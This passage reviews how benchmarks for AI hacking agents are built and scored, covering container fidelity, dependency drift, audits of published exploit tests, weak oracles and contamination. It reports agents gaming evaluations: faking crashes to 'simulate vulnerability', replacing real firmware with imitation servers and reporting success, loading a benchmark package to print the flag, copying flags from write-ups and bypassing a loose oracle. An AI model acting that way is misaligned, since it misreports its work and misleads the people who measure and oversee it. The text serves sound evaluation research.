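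Thirty hosts have no harmless services, and each of the four other levels has 120 hosts. Comparing the levels can show whether an agent struggles to exploit the vulnerability or to find it among distractions. The 510 hosts share only 30 vulnerabilities, so each vulnerability appears on an average of 17 hosts, and an agent that knows one attack can succeed many times. The results are therefore not 510 independent pieces of evidence about an agent's range of skills.

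TermiBench includes only flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely. Getting a shell is a clear and useful measure of success for these flaws, but it would exclude an attack that steals private data without gaining control of the machine. *AutoPT* allows for such cases by using a different success string for each vulnerability. A benchmark with a single definition of success is easier to score, but it covers fewer kinds of attack.

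### What containers can and cannot reproduce

A container uses its host's kernel, so a Linux computer can't run a Windows target in a container. Happe and Cito note that using containers effectively rules out Windows tasks. VulnHub-style virtual machines don't have this limitation.

Kernel flaws are also unsuitable because a container uses the kernel of the tester's computer. That kernel may already be patched, and if it isn't, a successful attack could compromise the computer.

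Containers can still reproduce many other ways of gaining administrator rights. AutoPenBench has five exercises on faulty permissions and similar problems. One of its CVEs is a flaw in sudo, a program that lets authorised users run commands as the administrator. These weaknesses are in programs and settings inside the container, so they don't require a vulnerable kernel.

A Docker network can support some network attacks. AutoPenBench, for example, includes one task in which the agent intercepts traffic and another in which it places itself between two machines. But a Docker network does not automatically provide the firewalls, monitoring systems or user activity of a company network. Nakata and Otsuka connected their containers to the same network segment as the host instead of using Docker's standard network, because they wanted to imitate real networks more flexibly.

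Their study is a rare direct comparison of virtual machines and containers. They ran Metasploitable 2 and 3 as virtual machines in VirtualBox, then made Docker containers from the same files, leaving out folders that containers don't need. They examined both versions with four vulnerability scanners and tried 21 Metasploit modules, some of which only gather information. All the modules worked and produced the same behaviour in both environments.

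The scanners initially missed some vulnerabilities in the containers, mostly because services had not started or needed different settings. After Nakata and Otsuka corrected this, three of the four scanners gave matching results for the containers and the virtual machines. The fourth, OWASP ZAP, which looks for flaws in websites, still gave different results. On Metasploitable 2, for example, it reported 358 possible cases of SQL injection, a type of attack on databases, in the virtual machine and 422 in the container.

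To summarise the results, Nakata and Otsuka used the Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items found in both environments by the number found in at least one:

$J = \dfrac{|A_{\mathrm{VM}} \cap A_{\mathrm{container}}|}{|A_{\mathrm{VM}} \cup A_{\mathrm{container}}|}$

A value of 1 means the two sets are identical. The paper gives 0.993 in its results but 0.997 in its conclusion. Both figures seem too high if each ZAP warning counts as a separate item, so the calculation probably grouped the warnings. The matching attack results are more convincing evidence than the overall score, because a scanner's warning doesn't prove that an attack would work.

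The high similarity also applies only to the kinds of flaw that the researchers considered suitable for containers. They excluded kernel vulnerabilities and attacks on resources that a container shares with its host. A container that used up its memory under the standard settings also slowed down the host, whereas a virtual machine that did so slowed down only itself. Docker can reduce this risk by limiting how much memory each container uses.

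Nakata and Otsuka report that containers used less than a tenth of the memory, processor time and storage of virtual machines, which makes it practical to run many tests at once. For a flaw in a Linux web application, using containers may lose little accuracy, but Happe and Cito recommend virtual machines when a test includes attacks on the operating system itself.

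## Do published containers still run, and do they test what they claim?

Saved container images don't change, but many published targets come as recipes that download software from other people's servers during each build. That software can change or disappear, a problem known as dependency drift. Drift may stop a target from starting, or the target may start normally but no longer contain the intended flaw.

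### How targets drift

Docker's recipes are text files called Dockerfiles. The first line usually names a base image, such as a small Debian Linux system with Python already installed. Later lines install packages, copy files and set the program the container will run.

Drift often begins with the base image. If the recipe names the image by a tag, such as python:3.11-slim, a later build may start from a newer image. Most users want this because the newer image contains the latest security fixes, but in a hacking test those fixes may close the hole an agent is supposed to find.

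Package versions can change in the same way. In *It's Not Just Timestamps*, Solarin (2026) built a short recipe twice and got two different images. The recipe named its base image by tag and installed two packages without specifying versions. A revised recipe that identified the base image by digest, specified a package version and fixed the timestamp produced the same image both times.

A container build can also fail because the packages it needs have moved. Debian supports each release for a limited number of years, then moves its packages from the main servers to an archive. A recipe that still uses the old address can't install them.

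Finished images can disappear too. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) point out in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* that images are large files that become unavailable unless someone deliberately archives them. If an online registry deletes a base image, only people with a saved copy can build the recipes that start from it. A digest doesn't help, because it identifies the image without supplying its contents.

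The tester's own computer may also change. An image normally contains programs for one type of processor, so one built for Intel-type processors won't run directly on an ARM computer, such as a recent Apple laptop. Emulation software can often translate between the two, but it is slower and may alter the low-level behaviour that some attacks depend on. A new operating system can also cause trouble, because containers share the host's kernel. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang report in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that they had to repair one target because it had problems on modern Linux kernels.

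### Loading a stored image or rebuilding it

Docker loads a stored image by unpacking files that have not changed since the original build. It doesn't contact Debian or any other package source, so the image loads even if those sources no longer exist. Rebuilding an image from scratch repeats every download and installation with whatever the servers offer that day.

Bo Chen of the Chinese Academy of Sciences encountered this difference in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, an August 2026 audit of published vulnerability tests. Three targets worked only after repairs of one to three lines each, which left the attack unchanged. Chen replaced the addresses of closed Debian package sources with archive.debian.org, Debian's archive, and corrected build scripts that were incompatible with the command shell. Stored images would have made the address change unnecessary.

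A repaired recipe doesn't always produce the original target. The archive holds a Debian release roughly as it stood at the end of its life, so some packages may be newer than those in the first build. If the flaw is in one of those packages, the rebuilt target may already contain the fix.

A program's version number may not reveal whether it is vulnerable. Lotfi, Katsis and Bertino (2025), in *Automated Vulnerability Validation and Verification*, built a target for a flaw in sudo using the Debian 11 package, whose version number, 1.9.5p2, falls within the vulnerable range. The attack failed because Debian had added the fix but kept the old version number. The researchers then compiled a vulnerable version from the original developers' source code. Had they published the Debian version as a test, every agent would have failed it, and the scores would have understated the agents' ability.

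Malka and colleagues distinguish three standards for a rebuilt image. The loosest is that the build finishes. The next is that the image contains the same software at the same versions, which they call functional reproducibility. The strictest is that every byte matches. The second standard is usually the important one for a hacking test, because a slightly newer library may block an attack, while a different date in a log file rarely affects it.

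Solarin measured how often ordinary software projects meet the loosest and strictest standards. From GitHub projects that had changed a Dockerfile in 2024, he drew a sample of 2,000 and tried to build one image from each. He succeeded with 1,123, or 56%. He then built each of these twice and compared the results:

| Result of two builds | Projects | Share of the 1,123 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical without any changes | 30 | 2.7% |
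| Identical after fixing timestamps | 209 | 18.6% |
| Still different | 884 | 78.7% |

The low share of identical images is less of a problem for hacking tests than it sounds, because many of the differences were in logs, caches and the order of files. When Solarin rebuilt Docker's official image for the Go programming language, two of its five layers differed from the published ones, but their sizes differed by only nine and two bytes. He ran both builds on the same system, so the experiment provides little evidence about drift over several years.

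The 44% of projects without a working build are a greater concern, since all of them had been active as recently as 2024. However, some builds failed because repositories were inaccessible or time ran out, and the projects were not security targets. The figure shows that a public recipe often isn't enough to produce a working build, but it can't be used to estimate how many vulnerable containers still work.

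### Which published tests still run?

Chen's audit deals more directly with security research, covering papers from January 2023 to August 2026 in which language models reproduce, exploit or repair known vulnerabilities. Chen found 815 records and kept 104 papers after removing duplicates and unsuitable studies.

Only 59 of the 104 papers (57%) had a main artifact (the published code or data) that was still publicly reachable. Two other papers had artifacts that passed the first check but disappeared before Chen could download them. Both were hosted on a website for anonymous peer review, where links expire after the review.

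Chen then tried to run 18 of the 59 artifacts. Ten completed their intended work without changes, including TermiBench, and one more did so after Chen installed missing packages. The other seven failed even with this help, including three agents discussed earlier: PentestGPT, AutoPT and PentestAgent.

The usual obstacles were missing or unsuitable lists of required packages, and dependence on outside services or datasets. Chen allowed only small repairs, and installing packages took no more than 132 seconds, so a more persistent team might have got some of the seven failed artifacts to run. A failure doesn't necessarily mean that a vulnerable target had stopped working, because an artifact can be something else, such as the agent itself in PentestGPT's case. With only 18 artifacts in the sample, the true share that run unchanged could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to three-quarters.

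### Does the attack exploit the named flaw?

A target can run without errors and still test the wrong thing. To investigate this, Chen examined all 102 cases in the collection that Lotfi and colleagues published with their paper. The collection was convenient because each case included a container set-up, an attack script and a claim of success or failure.

Lotfi and colleagues had used language models, mainly GPT-4o, to generate these cases. Their system read the description of a CVE, gathered related information from the web and worked out what a successful attack should do. It then wrote a script that built the containers, ran the attack and checked the result. If something failed, it gave the error messages back to the model and tried again. Researchers helped with some cases. The team reported success on 71 of the 102 CVEs.

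Chen first compared the CVE number in each script with the one on its folder and found that they differed in 58 of the 102 cases. Some of these mismatches may be harmless slips, and Chen doesn't count how many of the 58 scripts attack the wrong flaw, but gives two examples that do. In one, the folder for CVE-2023-25668, a flaw in the machine-learning library TensorFlow, contains an attack on another TensorFlow flaw, CVE-2023-25676. Lotfi and colleagues present CVE-2023-25668 as the worked example in their appendix.

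Before running the cases, Chen wrote down the effect that each attack should have, based on the US National Vulnerability Database. Chen then looked for increasingly strong evidence that an attack had exploited the named flaw:

| Check | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | The run produces a crash, error or success message that suggests an attack | 34 of 87 runs |
| Expected effect | The signal fits the behaviour described for that CVE | 23 of the 34 signals |
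| Harmless input | The signal disappears when the script uses harmless input | 9 of 19 cases; 7 failed and 3 gave no verdict |
| Patched software | The signal disappears when the same attack runs against repaired software | 10 of 30 cases with a verdict; 20 failed |

Chen calls this a ladder, although an attack can pass either of the last two checks and fail the other. Trying harmless input tests whether the signal depends on the attack, and trying the attack on patched software tests whether it depends on the flaw. Chen counted a case as fully confirmed only if it showed the expected effect and passed both checks.

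Two cases met this standard. One involves Beego, a framework for building websites in Go. Version 2.3.5 puts an attacker's text into a web page without making it safe, which can let the attacker run code in a visitor's browser. Version 2.3.6 makes the text safe first. The same attack worked on 2.3.5 and failed on 2.3.6, as it should.

This doesn't mean Chen disproved the other 100 cases. Of the 34 signals in the main run, 25 failed at least one check, and seven failed none but lacked a verdict on at least one. For three of those seven, Chen could not build the patched version. Four other cases gave a signal in a pilot run but failed on patched software. Most of the rest produced no signal, which might reflect a broken environment rather than a bad attack.

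### A crash that proved too little

The clearest example of a misleading success involves CVE-2020-1967, a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that many programs use for encrypted connections. The flaw lets an attacker crash a program by sending a malformed message while the connection is being set up. Lotfi and colleagues counted it among their successes.

When Chen ran the script, OpenSSL crashed as expected. The result passed the first two checks because there was a signal and it matched the description of the flaw. But OpenSSL 1.1.1g, which contains the official fix, also crashed.

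Instead of sending a malformed message, the script had called one of OpenSSL's internal checks directly and given it an empty value where it needed real data. A comment in the script described this as a way to "simulate vulnerability". Doing this can crash any version of OpenSSL, and the crash had nothing to do with the flaw. A test that counted any crash as a success would also have passed an agent that did this.

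This is why a patched counterfactual, which repeats the same attack against repaired software, is a useful check. The tester doesn't need to understand every detail of the attack. Ideally the two targets differ only in the fix, so a difference in the result must come from the flaw.

Other scripts in the collection had different faults. One printed its success message whether or not anything had happened. Another, for a flaw in the programming language Rust, treated an error that the script itself had caused as proof of the attack. The attack on Log4j, a Java logging library, did run its code, but the oracle wrongly reported a failure because it checked for a file that the attack never created.

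To see how common such mistakes were, Chen compared the scripts' own success messages with the results on patched software. There were 30 cases with a verdict, ten in which the signal disappeared on the patched version and 20 in which it remained. The scripts announced success in six of the ten and in 11 of the 20. Two standard measures summarise this:

$\text{sensitivity} = \dfrac{\text{genuine signals that the oracle recognised}}{\text{all genuine signals}} = \dfrac{6}{10} = 60\%$

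$\text{specificity} = \dfrac{\text{false signals that the oracle rejected}}{\text{all false signals}} = \dfrac{9}{20} = 45\%$

An oracle that reported success at random 60% of the time would have an expected sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 40%, so these oracles did hardly better than chance. But the sample is small, and the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 31% to 83% for sensitivity and 26% to 66% for specificity.

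The calculation also treats every signal that disappeared on patched software as genuine, although five of those ten signals had failed the earlier check because they didn't match the expected effect. The patched test is strong evidence when combined with the other checks, but it doesn't perfectly identify which signals are genuine.

### How far do Chen's results apply?

The audit is a preprint by a single author, Chen, who describes its results as exploratory. Chen fixed the method in advance but has fully applied the case-by-case checks to only one collection. The planned statistical analysis needs cases from many papers.

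Dependency drift also affected the audit. To create patched versions of some targets, Chen tried to install updated packages from end-of-life Debian releases. Some of those package sources didn't contain the fix, so the supposedly patched software would still have been vulnerable. A successful attack on it wouldn't show that the script was faulty. Chen counts such cases among the 20 failures but doesn't say how many there were, so 20 in 30 probably overstates the share of bad attacks.

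In two further cases, both in Go, the base images already contained the fix, so the software was not vulnerable, yet the scripts still produced a signal. The fix could have been present because a tag had moved to a newer image, although Chen doesn't establish the cause.

Chen is also somewhat unfair to Lotfi and colleagues about how they verified attacks. Their list of successes has a column for checks of an attack's final effect, and most entries are negative. According to Lotfi and colleagues, the column records only manual checks, which they made when automatic ones were impossible or had failed. Chen takes the negative entries to mean that nobody verified the effect. Automatic checks existed, but the audit shows that many were poor.

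The most important limit is that a language model wrote the environment, the attack and often the oracle, so the same misunderstanding could affect all three. Lotfi and colleagues knew that the model sometimes simulated success and added a review step to catch this, but the model also did the review. Vulhub's entries, which volunteers write by hand, may also drift or contain mistakes, but Chen's percentages can't be used to estimate how many do.

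### Faults in hand-built benchmarks

People make mistakes too. Lee and colleagues found this when they prepared NYU CTF Bench for comparison with live competitions. Shao and colleagues had already checked its tasks by hand, but Lee's team identified 26 of 210 that seemed to need changes:

| Cause | Tasks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Missing Docker files | 9 | 6 rebuilt |
| Links to internal networks or web addresses that no longer worked | 7 | 4 rebuilt |
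| Missing task files or information | 5 | None rebuilt |
| Unusual features that seemed deliberate, such as fake flags | 5 | Left unchanged |

The paper's text gives five rebuilt tasks in the second group but names only four, and its table also shows four. The tasks in the last group aren't really faulty, which leaves 21 defective tasks (10% of the benchmark), 11 of which could not be repaired.

Counting defective tasks as failures could affect scores considerably, because success rates in Lee's experiments were only 11% to 19%. A rebuilt task is also not quite the original, since the researchers had to write the missing Docker files themselves. They seem to have been cautious and excluded the rebuilt tasks too. The paper describes excluding only the tasks they couldn't recover, but its final total of 180 fits only if they left out all 26, plus four used during development.

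Although defective tasks usually lower agents' scores, weak oracles can inflate them. CVE-Bench, a set of 40 tasks based on real flaws in web applications, had two oracles that were too easy to satisfy until Zhu and colleagues corrected them in version 2.0.

One oracle, for attacks that trick a website into contacting another server, checked only whether that server had received a request. The researchers became suspicious when an agent using GPT-4o repeatedly solved a difficult task of this kind. The agent's computer was on the same Docker network as the server, and the agent had contacted the server directly. Version 2.0 accepts only requests that come from the website. This change affected three tasks and reduced agents' success rates by up to 10%.

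The other oracle covered attacks in which an attacker adds a delay to a database query and learns secret information from the website's response time. The oracle looked for the delay command in the database's log, but an agent could put the command in a part of the query that the database never executed. Agents now have to extract actual data. This change affected nine tasks and reduced success rates by up to 32.5%.

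The 32.5% must be either a relative decline or a fall on the nine affected tasks alone, because those tasks make up only 22.5% of the 40-task benchmark and couldn't lower the overall score by 32.5 percentage points. It is also the largest decline for any agent, not the average. Even so, a loose oracle had clearly inflated some scores, and results from the two versions are not directly comparable.

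Version 2.0 also includes many smaller corrections. Two tasks had counted a failed login as a success, and another had let agents open an administrator's page without a password. Some results had depended on whether the website or the program checking it started first. Several tasks used the same version of LoLLMS, an application with multiple known flaws, so an agent could solve more than one task at a time. Version 2.0 restricts parts of the application to prevent this.

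They also began using package lock files, which record exact package versions so that later builds install the same ones. This reduces drift, but the packages must still be available.

Testers can't always check a target by running a known solution. Chen found that CVE-Bench included a solution for only one of its 40 tasks, and that this solution failed when Chen tried it. Zhu and colleagues had changed that task for version 2.0, so the solution may have failed because it didn't match the changed task.

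### A benchmark that plans for drift

In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tried to prevent these problems from the start. Their benchmark contains 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An agent receives the vulnerable source code and the official fix, and has to turn the flaw into a working attack.

The recipes identify the Debian base image by digest and always take packages from the same dated copy of Debian's packages on snapshot.debian.org. This is more precise than using the archive of a closed release. Lee and Brumley also fixed the versions of V8's source code, build tools and other dependencies. A rebuild should therefore use the same software as the original, as long as the servers that hold it remain online.

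Each image already contains compiled programs, with five builds of the vulnerable version and four of the fixed one, so testers don't have to rebuild anything to grade an attack. The agent can modify and recompile the source code while it works, but the oracle always uses the original builds, so an agent that weakens its own copy of V8 doesn't change its score.

The oracle divides an attack into 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to taking full control of the program. A crash counts only if the same file crashes the vulnerable version and the fixed version exits normally. This rule would have rejected the misleading OpenSSL script. For more advanced achievements, the oracle sets a new random challenge, such as reading a secret number from a protected part of memory, so an agent can't pass by printing a success message or repeating an old answer.

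Each attack must work in three rounds with different random values. This protects against lucky guesses, but it also denies credit to attacks that work only some of the time. The part of the oracle that compares crashes often misses flaws that make V8 produce incorrect code without crashing.

Some tasks can still be solved under the strict oracle. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released publicly, took full control in 18 of the 41 cases during the main experiment. None of the eight public models did so under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 did once when run with OpenAI's own coding agent.

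The main drawback is storage. Each image takes up about 80 gigabytes before compression, so separate copies of all 41 would need about 3.3 terabytes. That is practical for a well-funded laboratory but awkward for a small team or a public collection with hundreds of entries. Lee and Brumley published the design in May 2026, so it is also too new to have a long-term record.

### Can agents rebuild missing targets?

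If an image has disappeared and its recipe no longer works, someone has to reconstruct the target from the remaining public information. Agents could save a lot of work here, but they would need to build the real software, not an imitation. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability on firmware, the software built into devices such as routers and cameras.

The agents received only a CVE number and general instructions. They had to identify the affected device, find its firmware online, extract the vulnerable program, make it run on another computer and trigger the flaw. The test covered 30 flaws, ten each of memory errors, command injection (tricking a device into running an attacker's commands) and ways around a login. Five models each attempted every flaw three times, for 450 runs in total.

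A language model graded the results and had to cite a file or log entry for any credit it gave. An agent had to use the real firmware to earn points for the last two stages, which were starting the program and triggering the flaw.

Agents succeeded in only eight of the 150 combinations of model and flaw (5.3%), counting the best of three attempts. GLM-5.2 accounted for five of these. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash had one each, and MiMo-V2.5 had none.

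The most common failure, in 204 of the 450 runs, was replacing the real target with a simulation. An agent might write a small Python server with a similar flaw, attack it and produce a convincing report. As with the OpenSSL script in Chen's audit, this demonstrated the general type of flaw without testing the actual software.

Agents sometimes gave up on the real target too soon. For one flaw in Xiaomi routers, agents in 14 of 15 runs assumed that the firmware was unavailable and built imitation servers. In the remaining run, the agent checked Xiaomi's download server and found the firmware. GLM-5.2 did better than the other models partly because it kept looking for files and planned alternatives in case its first approach failed.

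The type of processor also made a large difference. Six of the 16 successful runs involved a Xiaomi router with the same kind of processor as the test computer, so the agents didn't need emulation. Six more used a version of MikroTik's router software designed for virtual machines. GLM-5.2 achieved the other four by running router programs through an emulator and imitating the parts of the device those programs relied on. These four runs contradict the paper's conclusion that success was possible only on devices with the same type of processor as the test computer.

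Firmware is especially hard to rebuild because manufacturers may encrypt it or remove old versions from their websites, and its programs often depend on particular hardware. A typical Vulhub entry runs an ordinary Linux application, so agents would probably find it easier to rebuild. *ReproBench* also used only one scaffold and relied on a language model for grading, which adds some uncertainty. Its low success rate therefore doesn't show that agents would be equally bad at restoring containers. But the frequent simulations are a good reason to check where an agent obtained its software, and to run the attack against a patched version, before adding a rebuilt target to a benchmark.

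## Do publicly documented targets measure skill or recall?

An agent without much hacking ability may pass a test because the answer is already public, even if the target runs correctly, contains the right flaw and has a strict oracle. Contamination means that the task or its solution was in the model's training data. Answer lookup means that the agent finds a published solution during the test.

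A remedy for lookup may do nothing about recall from training, and vice versa. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, points out that lookup can happen even when a task is too new to have been in the training data. Conversely, cutting off internet access doesn't remove what a model learned in training. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, add that lookup is a property of a particular run. It depends on what access each tester gives the agent, so a benchmark's designers can't rule it out for everyone.

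### Why open targets give away their answers

Publishing a test's files, flags and solutions lets other teams rerun it, but these may also end up in a model's training data, and an agent with internet access can find them. NYU CTF Bench, for example, comes with a Python package for loading its tasks. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, an agent installed this package, loaded the task it was supposed to be solving and printed the flag.

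Competitors and organisers often post write-ups after an event, so keeping the flags out of the published files wouldn't be enough to rule out recall. Vulhub's entries include instructions for reproducing each flaw. Even a secret test based on a CVE has this problem to some extent, since public descriptions of the flaw may have been in the training data.

A test should reward a model for knowing common flaws and how to exploit them, because a good penetration tester knows them too. The score becomes misleading when the model or agent has information that a real attacker wouldn't have, such as the flag or a guide to that exact machine. Knowledge of a specific CVE is harder to classify, because real attackers can also read about it and download published exploits.

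### Old tasks against live ones

Lee and colleagues compared old tasks with new ones using CTFusion, their system for entering several agents in a live competition through one team account. With an ordinary shared account, each agent would have seen which tasks the others had solved and could not have attempted those tasks from scratch.

CTFusion avoids this with a proxy, a program that sits between the agents and the competition's website. Each agent works in its own container and submits its flags to the proxy, which passes them to the organisers until one agent solves the task. After that, the proxy checks the other agents' flags itself and still shows them the task as unsolved.

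In July and August 2025, the researchers entered five competitions: CubeCTF, UIUCTF, WWCTF, SekaiCTF and scriptCTF. They combined three models with two agent scaffolds, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, and allowed three attempts per task at about $3 each. They also ran the same six combinations on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023.

| Model | Scaffold | NYU CTF Bench | Live competitions |
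|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | EnIGMA | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | D-CIPHER | 14.4% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | EnIGMA | 17.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | D-CIPHER | 12.8% | 5.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | EnIGMA | 12.2% | 5.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | D-CIPHER | 10.6% | 5.1% |

On average, the agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. Every combination did worse in the live competitions, but the counts are small. The percentages are consistent with a total of 176 live tasks, of which the best combination solved 17 and three others solved nine each. At SekaiCTF, only one of the six combinations solved enough tasks to appear in the ranking.

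### Adding a search tool

Lee and colleagues studied lookup by giving D-CIPHER a web search tool and rerunning it on the old tasks. Its success rate rose from 12.59% to 24.07%. They found 71 lookups in the logs. The agent copied a flag in 63 of them and used a write-up in the other eight.

The agent made these lookups partly because its prompt required every plan to begin with a web search. The version of the prompt for attacks on compiled programs also suggested researching "techniques and solutions". Human competitors also start by searching, as Lee and colleagues argue, but in a live competition they can't find a write-up of a task that has just appeared.

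Some of the searches were clearly legitimate. On the task target_practice, the agent looked up general exploitation techniques, then analysed the program and found a way to make it print the flag. The version of D-CIPHER without web search solved it too.

It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement came from cheating. The success rates are consistent with 68 and 130 solved tasks out of 540 (three models on 180 tasks). The gain of 62 is close to the 71 lookups, but Lee and colleagues don't report how many lookups led to a solution or how many of those tasks the agent could have solved without looking them up.

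### Telling the model not to remember

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tested whether D-CIPHER relied on remembered solutions. They told the version without the search tool not to use "any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment". The success rate fell from 14.4% to 9.4% with GPT-4.1 and from 12.8% to 10.0% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Together, the two models solved 35 of 360 tasks (9.7%), down from 49 (13.6%), a relative fall of 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was no longer available.

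The 71 lookups came from the version with web search, and the 29% fall came from changing the prompt of the version without it. In their survey, He and colleagues confuse these experiments, describing the lookups as "memorization events" and attributing the fall to their removal.

The prompt experiment is also weak evidence of contamination. A model can't forget on instruction, and nobody can check whether it complied. Taking the instruction literally might also have made it avoid ordinary security knowledge or stop sooner. D-CIPHER can reach the internet through its command line, so the instruction may have prevented some lookups. The difference of 14 tasks in 360 could also be partly due to chance.

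### What explains the gap?

The models may have had a higher success rate on the old tasks than in live competitions because they had memorised some of the old ones. All three models had training data from 2024 or later, while the newest tasks in NYU CTF Bench date from 2023. But the live tasks may also have been harder, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these explanations.

Lee and colleagues' main evidence on difficulty is the weight CTFtime gives each event, which reflects participation, results and community votes. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6. They call this broadly comparable, but the difference suggests that the live tasks were harder. The weights also apply to whole events, which can contain both easy and very hard tasks.

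The mix of subjects could also affect scores. On NYU CTF Bench, the agents solved an average of 4.8% of the forensics tasks and 26.7% of the miscellaneous ones. Agents would therefore score lower on a competition with more forensics tasks, even if no model had memorised anything.

A better comparison would match old and new tasks by subject and by the share of human teams that solved them, and include a model trained before any of the tasks appeared. If that model did equally well on both sets while newer models did better on the old tasks, contamination would be the more likely explanation for the gap.

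Researchers can't settle the question by repeating the original comparison, because the competitions have ended. CTFusion can enter new agents in new competitions, but any difference from the earlier scores would partly reflect the change in tasks.

### Newer models and unseen tasks

The models in Lee's experiments are now well behind the best available, and later results are very different. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) compared 12 autonomous agents with the ten best human teams in a competition. The strongest agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored enough points for second place in about four hours, with $95 in model fees. Agents built on general-purpose scaffolds did much better than those on scaffolds designed for CTFs, so Lee's choice of EnIGMA and D-CIPHER may also have lowered the live scores.

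*STRIATUM-CTF* (2026) reports that a team using its agent also won a live event against human teams. The team scored 215 points to the runner-up's 205 in a four-hour competition at Florida State University in November 2025. Only 22 teams solved anything, so this was a much smaller contest than the ones Lee and colleagues entered.

*The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top team at Insomni'hack solved 27 of 30 tasks using AI. Of the other three, one required a physical games console, one required persuading the organisers in person, and one involved about eight gigabytes of data. The result includes human help, so it doesn't measure what an agent can do alone. Still, these cases make it hard to argue that agents succeed only on tasks they have memorised.

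They don't show that old benchmarks are free of contamination, however. Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, address this more directly by tracing how agents obtained each flag. They ran six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 tasks from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, Hack The Box and a smaller collection called CTFTiny. The agents used D-CIPHER and produced 1,056 flags:

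| How the agent obtained the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| By carrying out an attack on the target | 770 | 72.9% |
| By working it out, without a visible attack | 115 | 10.9% |
| By reading a flag that was exposed in the test environment | 151 | 14.3% |
| By remembering it or looking it up | 17 | 1.6% |
| By other or unclear means | 3 | 0.3% |

Flags exposed by the target were almost nine times as common as flags the models remembered or looked up. In robust_cbc, for example, the target revealed the flag directly, so all six models obtained it without performing the intended attack. Milner and colleagues note that an attack on a very easy task can look like a shortcut, so some of these cases may be harmless.

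The 1.6% is best read as a minimum for recall, because the log of a successful attack looks the same whether the model remembered the method from a write-up or worked it out itself. The study shows that agents rarely recite a flag from memory, but not how often they remember how to get one.

Models seem more likely to recall or look up a flag when the target is broken. In one Cybench task, Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach the target, so it found a write-up containing the flag in the organisers' public repository. In an InterCode-CTF task, DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to download the program it needed, called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag anyway. An ordinary oracle would have counted both as successes, even though neither agent attacked a working target.

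### Using newer tasks

A task first published after a model's training data ended can't be in that data. Using such tasks is the most direct protection against contamination, but each one works only until the next generation of models, whose training data may include it. Testers then need new tasks, and they have to show that these are as hard as the old ones before comparing scores. They also have to trust the developer's stated cut-off date, which outsiders usually can't verify.

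New tasks can also resemble old ones closely enough for a model to apply a familiar solution. Angulo and colleagues treat this as a separate kind of contamination, but whether it counts as contamination in hacking depends partly on how the term is defined. Recognising a standard mistake in a new program is a real skill, though a test made only of standard mistakes gives little evidence of an agent's ability to find unusual ones.

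Protection against lookup lasts even less time, because solutions often appear soon after a competition ends. Lee and colleagues recommend relying mainly on live tests and secondarily on fixed benchmarks. This reduces the risk of inflated scores, but later models can't be run on the same tasks.

### Changing names and flags

Generating a new flag for each run takes little effort and makes a memorised one useless. If an agent submits the old flag, the tester has clear evidence of recall or lookup. Renaming containers, as Wang and colleagues did for CHECKMATE, removes another clue to the target's identity. Neither change prevents a model from recalling how to carry out the attack.

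Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, tested whether larger changes to a task's code affect how well models solve it. They made 23 altered versions of each of 16 Python tasks, two from Cybench and 14 from InterCode-CTF. They renamed variables and functions, added useless code, or scrambled the program with an obfuscation tool. The known solution still worked on every version. Nine models, some with more than one reasoning setting, attempted each version five times.

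Renaming made little difference, which suggests that the models weren't relying on familiar names. Success fell to 64% when the researchers combined several types of useless code, and to 28% when they used the obfuscation tool alone. But these changes also make a program harder to understand even for someone who has never seen it, so the drop in success doesn't measure memorisation.

The researchers had also selected tasks that earlier models could solve reliably, which left out most of Cybench, so the results may not apply to harder tasks, where a remembered solution would help more. Disguising tasks also creates the extra work of checking that each version is still solvable. Honarvar and colleagues automated this check but had to drop several InterCode-CTF tasks whose supplied solutions were missing or faulty.

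### Marker strings

A marker string, or canary string, is a unique sequence of characters that benchmark creators put in their files. Model developers can search for it and leave those files out of their training data. If a model can reproduce the string, it was probably trained on the files or a copy of them.

Adding a marker string takes almost no effort, but it depends on developers' cooperation. A write-up on someone else's website won't normally contain the string, and adding one now doesn't help with models that have already trained on the task. A model that fails to reproduce the string may still have trained on the benchmark. Marker strings also don't stop an agent from looking up an answer, so they are useful mainly alongside other measures.

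### Keeping tasks private

Models can't memorise tasks and solutions that never become public, and agents can't find them online. CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench combines public and private tasks. Comparing scores on the two sets could reveal contamination if the sets were equally difficult.

Outsiders can't rerun private tasks or check them for mistakes. Anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers also has to send the tasks to that developer, so the tasks stay secret only if the developer keeps them out of future training data.

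Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a test set private prevents only direct contamination, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. A new private container with an old CVE, for example, may still test knowledge of a published attack.

Private tasks can have weak success checks too. On CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but instead sent it endless random data until it stopped responding. The model hadn't found the answer, so keeping the task more secret wouldn't have prevented this.

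### Blocking the web

Cutting off internet access stops an agent from looking up the answer, unless the answer is somewhere in the test environment. CAISI once left a Cybench flag in a configuration file that agents could read. It is therefore worth searching the files for the flag before a test, as well as blocking the network.

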